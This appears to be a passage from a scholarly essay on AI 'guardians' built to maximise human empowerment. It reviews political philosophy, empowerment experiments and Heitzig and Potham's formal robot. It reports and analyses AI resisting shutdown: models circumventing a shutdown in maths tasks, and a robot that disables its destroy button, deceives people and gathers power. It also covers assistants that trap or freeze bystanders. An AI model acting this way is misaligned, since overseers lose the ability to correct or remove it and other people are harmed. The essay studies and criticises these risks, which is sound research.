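People who define freedom as non-interference reject the claim that permission is worthless. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, argue that a power to interfere reduces someone's freedom in proportion to the chance that its holder would use it if the person tried to act. This account explains much of what is wrong with having a master. A slave who avoids the whip by flattery is unfree because many courses of action, including dropping the flattery, would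 bring punishment. But if a master were extremely unlikely to interfere whatever the slave did, the slave would have no cause for constant fear, and Carter and Shnayderman see no reason to call the slave unfree.

They also argue that the republican standard is impossible to meet, because some group might always acquire the means to take over the state and rule as it pleased. If the possibility of such power makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. On this argument, humans in the lever example would have had no secure controls for a guardian to take. But Pettit asks only for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and sometimes social pressure is enough to restrain the powerful. The threat of gossip or ostracism seems unlikely to restrain a guardian that held all ten controls.

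In the lever example, the two accounts assign different values, as fractions of a bit, to each control the guardian holds. If the guardian could do as it liked with those controls, a strict republican would set the fraction at zero, and a defender of non-interference would set it at the probability that the guardian obeys. With safety starting at 50%, the guardian does best to take five controls if the fraction is one half (5.6 expected bits), and all ten if it is two-thirds or more. On the non-interference account, a guardian that was 99% likely to obey would therefore take all ten, for 9.9 expected bits.

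That last result depends on the doubtful assumption that the chance of obedience stays the same as the guardian takes more. Carter and Shnayderman quote the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who argues that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. If so, someone who cares only about interference also has reason to limit a guardian. But the philosopher Jonah Goldwater, who also defends the non-interference view, argues that although government regulation interferes with people, protection from even greater interference can outweigh this. A guardian could use the same argument to justify taking controls.

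Keeping people strong enough to check the guardian carries its own risk. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if the people have enough power to resist their government, they also have enough to dominate any individual. Humans who could jointly overrule a guardian could also jointly crush a minority, whose options the guardian would be responsible for protecting.

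Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that attacks every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that could act against human interests would stop the attacks, while an AI that never could would let them happen. Luck thinks the world with the AI that can intervene is clearly better, even though that AI dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping us for the right reasons, much as children are better off with parents who have power over them. But Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold this power.

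The example supports an AI with good moral judgment more than it supports a guardian. A mandate to preserve human options gives no weight to aliens, so a guardian might stop the attack only if it put humans at risk, and might help if the attack made them safer. Luck shows only that people might reasonably give up some options, not that options held by permission are as good as any others. A more useful test for a guardian's designers, suggested by the keys, is whether people could take a control back without the guardian's cooperation. If they could, it is reasonable to count the control as theirs. A control they could only ask for should count for less, and less still as the guardian becomes harder to resist.

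### Cannell's case for altruistic empowerment

The most enthusiastic case for giving an AI this kind of goal is Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power. He argues that an AI can therefore help people without first working out what they value, because it "simply needs to empower us."

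Cannell argues that at least one of four claims must be true: (1) instrumental convergence is false, (2) a drive for empowerment is useless for building general AI, (3) such an AI never learns to model itself and others, or (4) the difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one is whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell finds the first three hard to believe. In Cannell's account, a selfish AI predicts possible futures, finds itself in each one and scores how much power it has there. An altruistic AI finds other people in the futures it predicts and scores their power instead. A reader objected that all four claims could be false, and nothing in the argument rules that out.

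Cannell argues that altruistic AIs would also begin by seeking power for themselves. At first, an AI would probably do best to improve itself, because a more capable AI could do more for people later. Altruistic and selfish AIs would therefore start with very similar plans and diverge only over time, depending on how far ahead they planned. Cannell calls this "probably bad news", because people might be unable to tell the two kinds of AI apart by what they say or do.

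This makes options held by permission riskier than the lever example suggests. People who watch an AI take its first few controls would learn little about whether it will use them on their behalf, and by the time its behaviour makes this clear, they may be unable to take the controls back. Cannell suggests examining the AI's internal workings, proving properties of its design and testing it in closed simulations, where it might reveal its goal sooner. But he considers corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down, unnecessary if the AI has the right goal from the start. It is strange to give up corrigibility on that basis, because an AI with the wrong goal would look the same at first.

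In the discussion under the essay, several readers objected to the goal itself. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI that only wants someone to be powerful doesn't care what they want power for. It would even oppose their using it, since using power often means losing some of it. The best outcome for such an AI might be to persuade or alter people until they wanted power for its own sake, whatever they had cared about before. Another reader described an AI that forces a person to act through a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no idea how to use it, like the person with seven useless switches.

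A reader, JenniferRM, imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding to die. An AI that maximised her options would presumably try to stop her. She added that it would resist smaller reductions too, because it would always prefer more options to fewer. Someone else mentioned protesters who have themselves tied to trees and tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean. People often want to commit to something and accept the consequences, even when this leaves them fewer options.

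Cannell replied that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title includes "almost". An AI could learn people's short-term wishes directly and combine the two. This would let someone buy an expensive dinner, but the proposal would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive, because the AI would again have to learn what people value. Its designers would also have to decide where the long term begins. If they set that boundary too far off, the AI would never let anyone spend their savings, and if they set it too near, the AI would be short-sighted.

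Cannell held that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, mainly by removing the suffering that leads to it, and so took the case as evidence for empowerment. An AI that served humanity as a whole might tolerate some suicides, since these would barely change the total. Neither answer gives any weight to the person's own decision. JenniferRM objected that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the proposal had failed. Cannell answered that negotiation would be unnecessary, because the AI would want to give people more power, including power over itself. It might eventually hand all its computing resources to people and decide that it had no further reason to exist, but until then people would have to trust it to give up its power.

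One objection came from an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can move in more directions than one on the ground. Cannell attributed this to the game being short, and argued that an AI that planned far enough ahead would choose to land if fuel were limited, running out meant death, and the pilot could live for years after landing.

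## What have assistants trained to widen people's options done?

The hovering copilot comes from a small line of research in which engineers score a machine by how many options someone else has, then observe what it does. The machines are simulated robots, helpers in simple games and a coding assistant, so none could guard humanity. But they face the same basic choice as a guardian, whether to act for people or leave things to them. Some widened one person's options while narrowing another's.

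### Three kinds of influence

Salge and Polani, whose robot stood in a laser beam to let a person pass, wanted substitutes for the Three Laws of Robotics. In these laws, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov told robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani replaced each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate:

- Human empowerment is how much the person's actions can influence what the person later senses. A robot that maximises it protects people and keeps out of their way.
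- Transfer empowerment is how much the person's actions can influence what the robot later senses. A robot that maximises it stays within the person's reach and responds to them predictably, which is a rough form of obedience.
- Robot empowerment is how much the robot's actions can influence what the robot later senses. A robot that maximises it tends to preserve itself, because a broken robot can't influence anything.

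In the laser scene, the robot's score measures only human empowerment. The robot has a reason to block the beam when the person is close enough to cross it within the few steps the calculation covers. The robot's exact position doesn't affect the score when it is far from the person, but standing right beside the person lowers the score because the robot gets in the way.

In a dungeon game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, a computer-controlled companion acted on a weighted sum of several of these quantities, including the player's empowerment and its own. When two enemies threatened them both, the companion first avoided being killed while the player took a minor wound, then rescued the player, and only then finished defending itself. Salge and Polani point out that a player might happily lose a little health to keep a companion. But the designers had included the companion's own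 empowerment in the sum, so the scene doesn't show that protecting people leads to self-preservation. In another version, the player could shoot an arrow that would kill the companion. The companion's calculations treated every move by the player as equally likely, so it stayed out of the line of fire until the researchers set it to trust the player.

Giving one party more influence can leave the other with less. Salge and Polani's simulated robot shuts down automatically when a person comes too close. Near that distance, the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it, so transfer empowerment, the person's influence over the robot, rises. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same area. Salge and Polani conclude that control of a shared variable, here the robot's position, is "a limited resource", because if one agent has full control, the other has none. They therefore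 prefer to reward a robot for people's influence over it rather than for its influence over people, which could give it a reason to take control away from them.

However, the total amount of influence isn't fixed. For example, nobody loses anything when the robot blocks the laser. In another simulation, the robot copies a person's movements whenever the person is in view, so the person can steer it from across the room. This influence depends on the robot's cooperation, whereas the automatic shutdown works without it. Both count in the same way toward transfer empowerment and the other measures of power.

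### From moving blocks to writing code

Assistants usually guess what a person wants and help them get it. In *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed skipping the guess. Suppose a robot controls four doors and doesn't know which room a person is heading for. If it guesses, it may open the wrong door. If it maximises the person's empowerment, it opens the two doors that lead to different places. It leaves the others shut because one is too small to walk through and the other leads somewhere the person can already go.

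Du and colleagues compared an assistant that guessed a person's goal with one that maximised the person's empowerment. They used a simulated grid where four heavy blocks surrounded the person and the assistant could move them. When the guessing assistant had a list of two possible goals that included the right one, the person always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal was missing from the list, the person succeeded only 55% of the time. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person then stood waiting beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. With the assistant that maximised empowerment, the person succeeded every time but needed 4.8 steps.

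Twenty people then tried to land the simulated spacecraft with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Adding a small bonus for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the success rate from 17% to 33%. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus was based on how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random flights.

The score measured where the craft could go, and the pilot and copilot were flying the same craft, so the copilot could raise the score by steadying the craft itself. Participants' comments suggested that they got more stability but less control over the side thrusters. When the copilot made the craft hover, it was also overriding the pilot, perhaps because the score didn't separate the pilot's options from the copilot's.

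In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques rewarded a helper for the number of states another agent could reach, which the helper could increase by, for example, opening a door. This number is easier to compute but, like the count of end states in the valley, it doesn't measure whether the other agent can influence the outcome.

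*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) returns to measuring influence, but counts only what the person actually does instead of everything they could do. Under this measure, called effective empowerment, the option of jumping off a cliff adds nothing for someone who never jumps. An assistant can learn to estimate effective empowerment by comparing how well it predicts later states when it knows the person's latest action and when it doesn't.

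Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and how well people do by their own standards:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) × (the person's average reward),

where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions and *e* is about 2.718. More effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum reward. The result requires a long enough time horizon and a world in which any state is reachable. It also assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states, much like the random goals in the power-seeking theorems. People who care about only a few states get no such guarantee.

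In the cooking game Overcooked, the new assistant worked with a simulated partner that had learned by imitation. It scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for AvE. Its lead over the random assistant was smaller in two other kitchens. In one of them, it learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. This gave the partner's choice more effect. Myers and colleagues did not test the assistant with real people.

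*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to large language models. Coding assistants often produce a long block of code based on one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when there was a decision to make.

Their method, called Empower, cuts finished programs at random points and multiplies together the probabilities that a language model gives to each successive piece of text after the cut. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold, which was 1 in 16 for the version that people tried. Suppose the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, for a product of about 0.65. The fourth piece, where the programmer picks an algorithm, has a probability of 0.05. Including it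 would bring the product down to about 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the assistant learns to stop after the third piece.

Predictable text relates to empowerment because it carries little information, so a person who types it has little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant may as well type it and leave the next real choice to the person. But the connection to empowerment is loose, because the calculation gives only an approximate upper limit on the influence of a single action, and the "human" programs in the training data came from another language model.

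In the study, eighteen people each worked on one of two programming problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was a small Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

| | With Empower | Without Empower |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
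| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but the assistant also made far fewer suggestions. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 without. People apparently preferred the assistant that did less for them. A summary of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that they liked having the easy tasks done and keeping "the interesting work". More participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study had only 18 people and two short problems, so it can't establish how widely the preference holds.

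Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power. They say their methods avoid this risk by focusing on collaboration with humans. But an assistant that collaborates with humans might still gather power for their sake. A better reason not to worry about this assistant is that Empower teaches it only what to type next and when to stop, not how to plan for anyone's future options.

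### When the assistant serves only one person

Myers and colleagues warned that designers must be careful about whose empowerment they maximise, and that someone could reverse the objective to weaken political opponents. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which other people lost influence without anyone intending it.

Yang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment. They add up a bystander's effective empowerment over a whole run, giving later steps slightly less weight. They then compare the total under a trained assistant with the total under a reference assistant, which in their experiments moves at random:

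disempowerment = (bystander's total with the random assistant) − (bystander's total with the trained assistant).

Any result above zero counts as disempowerment. Yang and colleagues prove that the result will be positive if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough that the bystander loses more from them than it gains from the assistant's other actions. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it implies that a room with opportunities to harm the bystander leads to disempowerment only if the assistant takes them.

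Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. The assistant moves boxes to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. It gets no credit for the bystander's options. The researchers gave the assistant four different sets of abilities and generated 100 layouts for each. They found disempowerment in the following shares of layouts:

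| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

When the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it, the two objectives gave similar results, and the differences could be due to chance. The choice of objective mattered much more when the assistant could move any box from anywhere.

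Giving assistants the power to freeze the bystander raised disempowerment from 58% to 96% for those that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removed that noise. For assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate went from 31% to 27%, a drop small enough to be chance. These assistants estimated the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the bystander moved at random, so they had already allowed for the bystander's movements and had little reason to stop them.

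This restraint may depend more on the method of calculation than on the aim of empowering someone. Salge and Polani observe that unpredictable neighbours reduce an agent's empowerment by making the results of its actions less certain. An assistant might therefore choose to freeze the bystander if it could foresee that this would make the results of the user's actions more certain. Yang and colleagues didn't test an assistant with that kind of foresight.

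A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. The rate for empowerment maximisers fell from 56% to 31% when they could move boxes without standing next to them. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to hurt the bystander by accident. This supports the idea that a stronger guardian could use gentler means, at least when its aim gives it no reason to prefer harsh ones.

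In some of the worst layouts, the assistants blocked or trapped the bystander. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood inside it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because letting them out would never help the user. The freezing assistant stopped the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

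The percentages combine harm with failure to help, because the baseline is a random assistant. A random assistant will sometimes move the box and free the trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves the box alone can count as disempowering the bystander. Yet the bystander may have lost nothing compared with having no assistant at all. The percentages also come from layouts designed to trap the user at the start, so they don't estimate how often assistants would disempower bystanders in ordinary life.

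In a preliminary trial on 110 separate layouts, Yang and colleagues tried to protect the bystander by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The assistant that served both increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

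A guardian of humanity would have no bystanders in this sense, since everyone's options would count. But it would still have to decide how much of one person's influence to give up for another's. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and say there is no correct answer about whom to put first. The joint assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder when there are more of them.

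### The assistant's own reach

These studies mostly score how much a person's actions affect what happens, not whether the person gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a device that 90% of the time delivers whichever of two goals a person pursues, and otherwise fails. An observer who sees the outcome learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing. Swapping the device's outputs doesn't change that figure, but the person then never gets the goal they pursued. The assistance experiments guard against this by also recording landings, finished dishes or goals reached. Heitzig and Potham include such a check in their measure by counting the goals a person could attain.

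The bigger gap on power-seeking is that the studies of trained assistants didn't measure the assistant's own empowerment. Their designers also fixed what each assistant could do. In Disempower-Grid, the researchers decided whether an assistant could freeze people, so it couldn't acquire that power itself. It had no budget to increase and no off-switch to disable. Of the four things people call power-seeking, it could control others, and sometimes did, but it couldn't acquire resources, become more capable during a run or entrench itself.

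Salge and Polani conjecture that, with a wider range of actions, a robot concerned only with human empowerment would also come to preserve itself and respond to people if it looked far enough ahead. Suppose a robot can save every robot on Earth from destruction by giving one person a small scratch. It would avoid the scratch if it looked only a moment ahead, but accept it if it considered the following years, because people would lose many useful machines and suffer worse injuries without them. They present this as an advantage because the robot would no longer need separate rules for protecting itself and serving people.

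The same reasoning could lead an AI guarding people's options to gather power. Salge and Polani expect responsiveness to emerge alongside self-preservation, but the two conflict when someone tries to switch the AI off. They didn't simulate such a case.

Such a case would need a long time horizon, and the experiments used short ones. The assistants in Disempower-Grid planned over runs of 50 steps but estimated empowerment only three steps ahead. Salge and Polani acknowledge that a short horizon can mislead a robot about what is good for people. For example, environmental laws restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot that looked only a few steps ahead would see only the restriction.

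A small change in horizon can be enough to change what an AI does. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. A number between 0 and 1, here called reliance, records how much of a person's behaviour follows the advice:

reliance next round = (1 − decay) × reliance now + pull × (1 − reliance now).

Decay is how quickly reliance fades, and pull is how strongly a message encourages it. If reliance is 0.2, decay is zero and a flattering message has a pull of 0.1, reliance rises to 0.28. Building reliance means giving up some approval now to get more in later rounds. In Oberman's worked example, the AI's best strategy is to build reliance if a session lasts sixteen rounds, but never to do so if it lasts fifteen. A test that is one round too short can therefore miss the incentive, though the example doesn't show what incentives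 a guardian would have, because this AI seeks approval instead of human empowerment.

Reliance also matters for an assistant whose only goal is to maximise people's options. Oberman describes a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and after a year can no longer find the route alone. The programmers who tried Empower used it for fifteen minutes, too little time to forget how to write routine code. After years of use, switching off such an assistant might leave programmers without options they had before they used it. The assistant would then have a reason to stay on, even if it had caused their dependence.

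## Would an AI that maximises human power let people remove it?

Programmers who have forgotten how to write routine code are one case of a more general problem. If people have more options with a guardian than without it, removing the guardian takes options away from them. Its mandate to maximise human options then gives it a reason to resist removal, even if it has no survival instinct. It would protect itself as it would protect a dam or a power station that people relied on, but it would step aside for a better guardian.

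This argument for entrenchment is strongest if removal is permanent, nothing would replace the guardian, and resisting would do people little harm. But being able to remove the guardian is also an option, so a guardian that prevents removal reduces people's options too. Whether it resists depends on whether that loss outweighs the options people would lose without it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the claim that instrumental convergence would make AI systems resist shutdown, since an AI may also have goals that conflict with its survival, such as respect for people's preferences and well-being. This is less reassuring for an AI charged with preserving people's options, because that goal gives it a reason to stay in place. To let people remove it, it would also have to respect their decision to do so.

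Experiments on shutdown haven't tested this reason. In one that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The resistance disappeared when other researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, but a guardian could fully understand such an instruction and still have a reason to disobey it.

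### From one person's goals to everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an AI would do under a precise version of the mandate. Their AI, which they call a robot, scores each situation by how much power people have in it and tends to choose actions that raise the score.

The calculation starts from their measure of one person's power in bits, *I*, which is log₂ of the sum of *C*² over the person's possible goals. The robot works out *C*, the discounted chance of attaining a goal, by looking one step ahead at a time:

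*C* now = 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise γ × (average *C* one step later).

If the situation ends before the person reaches the goal, *C* is 0. A goal that someone would certainly reach in two steps has *C* = γ², where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The robot's model of how people behave can include their mistakes and what they expect of one another.

When there are several people, the robot combines their power:

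*P* = −log₂ (the sum of 2^(−ξ*I*) over all people).

The number ξ sets how strongly the robot favours people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and the robot serves two people, Ana and Ben. Ana has four goals she is certain to reach if she chooses them, so she has two bits of power. Ben has two such goals, so he has one bit.

| What the robot does | Ana's power | Ben's power | Sum of 2^(−*I*) | Combined power *P* |
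|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Gives Ana one more bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| Gives Ben one more bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Gives Ana eight more bits and takes Ben's last one | 10 bits | 0 bits | 1.001 | −0.001 |

The robot does better by helping Ben than by helping Ana, and no gain for Ana could make up for taking Ben's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if everyone starts with one bit, gains to *k* other people can never make up for taking one person's bit, as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, that protects Ben's bit against one other person's gains but not against two people's. If Ana and a third person each rose from one bit to three, combined power would go up even if Ben lost his only bit. Protecting one person's last bit against the gains of eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33.

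The robot also has to compare different times and uncertain outcomes:

*L* = −log₂ E[(the sum of γᵣ^*t* × 2^(−η*P*) over all future steps *t*)^ρ].

E averages over possible outcomes, and γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. Raising η makes the robot keep people's power steadier over time, and raising ρ makes it more averse to risk. With both set to 1, the robot tries to minimise the expected discounted total of 2^(−*P*), which already makes it cautious. Suppose it can either give Ana and Ben one bit each for certain, or toss a coin that gives both of them three bits or none. The coin toss gives each of them 1.5 bits on average. But it adds 0.25 to the total if they get three bits and 2 if they get none, an average of 1.125. The certain option adds only 1, so the robot chooses that.

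Finally, the robot maximises softly. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the robot is 2^β times as likely to choose it, or 32 times at β = 5. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation because any measure of power will almost certainly miss something important, and a robot that pushed its score as high as possible might badly damage whatever the measure left out.

### A pause button and a destroy button

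One of their propositions concerns a person who can switch the robot off. The person has *y* bits of power while the robot runs and only *x* bits when it doesn't. A pause button stops the robot until the person presses it again, and a destroy button stops it for good. The robot can disable either button. Each working button gives the person one more bit, because they could want each of their usual outcomes with the button either pressed or unpressed. The robot expects the person to pause it with fixed probability *p* at each step and to destroy it with fixed probability *q*. For this proof, it always takes the highest-scoring action.

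For most values of these numbers, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless pauses are too likely or the person would lose too much from them.

Suppose, for example, that the person has five bits with the robot's help and two without it, and that ξ, η and ρ are all 1. With no working buttons, each step adds 1/32 to the total that the robot tries to keep small. With a pause button, each step adds 1/64 while the robot runs and 1/8 while it is paused. The robot therefore leaves the button working if it expects to spend less than about a seventh of its time paused.

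A working destroy button would save another 1/128 on each step, but after someone presses it, every later step adds 1/4. At a discount factor of 0.99, that totals 25, compared with about 1.6 if the robot had kept running. The robot therefore leaves this button working only if it expects a press less than about once in 3,000 steps. It can accept many pauses for the extra bit because they end, but destruction permanently ends its help to the person.

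The same calculation gives these limits for other amounts of help, assuming that pauses are rare when the robot decides about the destroy button:

| How much the robot's help adds | Pausing the robot accepts | Chance of destruction per step the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | Any amount | 1 in 200 |
| 1 bit | Any amount | 1 in 600 |
| 3 bits | 1 step in 7 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10 bits | 1 step in 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

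The more a guardian does for people, the less willing it is to let them remove it. Yet even a robot that gave no help would disable its destroy button if it expected people to press it more than about once in 200 steps. This is because pressing the button uses up the options that the buttons provided, much as the council used up its options by planting a forest.

The limits in the table are stricter than those Heitzig and Potham report. In their appendix, they calculate that a robot whose help raises a person from 90 bits to 100 would accept pauses on up to about one step in 11. But they put bits into a formula that suits numbers of goals, and their own objective gives about one step in 1,000. The 2025 version of their proposal does count goals, and each button adds one goal instead of one bit. In one of its examples, a person has 100 goals with the robot's help and a 1 in 1,000 chance of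 pressing the destroy button at each step. The robot leaves the button working only if the person would keep at least about 92 of those goals without the robot. The two versions give different numbers, but in both, the robot usually protects itself from destruction.

The model leaves out some reasons to allow removal. People can't replace the robot; if they could, they would lose much less by destroying it. The robot also treats each press as a chance event and forms no beliefs about what the person wants, so it can't learn from a press that it has made a mistake.

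### Confirmations and commitments

In other situations the robot is more obliging. Suppose someone wants it to do either A or B but names the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot can ask for confirmation any number of times, and it starts again if the answers differ. At a discount factor of 0.99, obeying the first order gives the person a discounted chance of 0.891 of getting what they want. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay. The robot therefore asks once and obeys if the two answers match.

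That calculation assumes a robot that cares only about the person's current power. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that also values the person's future power to ask for confirmation more often, since each delay keeps the decision open longer. Destroying a guardian is irreversible, so a far-sighted guardian might ask many times whether people were sure.

The robot also has a reason to make binding commitments. Suppose it can do A or B, and it offers the person two buttons. If it commits to what each button does, the person can get either outcome for certain and has one bit of power. If the buttons are unlabelled, the person can only guess, and their power is −1 bit. If the robot does A without waiting for a choice, the person has 0 bits, which is more than with unlabelled buttons but less than with the commitment.

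Heitzig and Potham prove a general result for a single, perfectly rational person and a robot that fully maximises its score. If the person has no preference about whether the robot commits itself, no choice is better for the robot than binding itself at the start to the plan it would have followed anyway. This makes the robot more predictable, so the person can plan around it, but the robot is no easier to remove. If its best plan includes disabling the destroy button, it will bind itself to that plan.

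### Inadvertent power-seeking

Heitzig and Potham also expect what they call "inadvertent power seeking", in which a robot that increases people's power gains even more for itself. For example, it might do research and share all of its findings, but people might understand only some of them.

In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches. Each switch controls some part of the world, but people can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The robot hands over the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches and four have readable labels, then after five boxes people have 20 switches and the robot has 30.

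At first the robot leaves its own switches alone, because it doesn't know what the person would want and flipping them takes time. But if the next box won't open until someone has flipped them, the robot flips them. If some of the switches could destroy the world, soft maximisation becomes dangerous, because the robot has some chance of flipping any switch it holds. A robot that accounted for its own possible mistakes would eventually stop opening boxes.

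The robot in this example never set out to control anyone, but it could use its 30 switches to resist removal, and its objective doesn't penalise it for having them. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested this prediction. Their 2025 version includes a small simulation that tested whether the robot would be helpful. In all five runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move aside so that a person could pass. The simulation didn't test whether the robot would let anyone switch it off.

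### When the measure is wrong

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be corrigible and also to "protect its own existence and functionality". They acknowledge that at times it might refuse to let people destroy or even pause it, and might manipulate their beliefs or widen the gap between its power and theirs. They reply that these actions aren't clearly undesirable, because it would take them only when they increased human power by the robot's own measure.

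This is a reasonable reply if the measure is right. Someone who tried to destroy a useful machine in a moment of anger might later be glad that the button hadn't worked. But people are most likely to want to remove an AI when they think it is making a mistake, and the mistake may be in the measure. Suppose the robot believes that a person has five bits of power with its help and two without it, when its help actually leaves them with one. Destroying the robot would give the person more power, but it still disables the button because it relies on its own estimates.

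The list of goals is one possible source of error. Suppose a person can attain four goals without the robot and a fifth, having a boat, with its help. The help adds about a third of a bit, so the robot accepts any amount of pausing and a chance of destruction of up to about 1 in 300 per step. Now suppose the list counts the boat as a separate goal in each of 28 colours, though the person doesn't care about the colour. The person appears to have 32 goals, and the robot's help appears to add three bits. Although nothing about the person's life has changed, the robot now accepts pauses on only one step in seven and a chance of destruction of up to 1 in 3,000, a tenth of the earlier limit.

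Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and warn that errors in the model of the world, the model of human behaviour or the choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking". They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a group that includes Heitzig, say they don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself. They also mention related work on how an AI that maximises people's ability to attain goals could manipulate which goals it counts. An AI that did this could make itself look indispensable.

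An accurate measure of goal attainment could still justify deception. In another example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. When both people have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other refuses. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will refuse, each does best by cooperating, so both do. This raises the robot's score and the average chance of success, from 2/3 to 3/4, but only because both people hold a false belief. A guardian could use the same reasoning to mislead people about how much they needed it. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between what people believe about one another and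 what its own model predicts, but that penalty wouldn't cover false beliefs about the robot.

Soft maximisation doesn't solve the problem either. If disabling the destroy button scores one bit better than leaving it on, a robot with β = 5 will still leave it on about 3% of the time. But it will do so at random, and will be no more likely to do so when its measure is wrong.

### Making the robot plan for its own failure

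To counter dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham propose that designers add to its model of the world a fixed chance, at every step, that it will break down and do nothing from then on. The suggested chance is greater than 1 − γᵣ, where γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, so it is more than 1% per step if γᵣ is 0.99. At least about half of the discounted future that the robot plans for would then come after its own failure.

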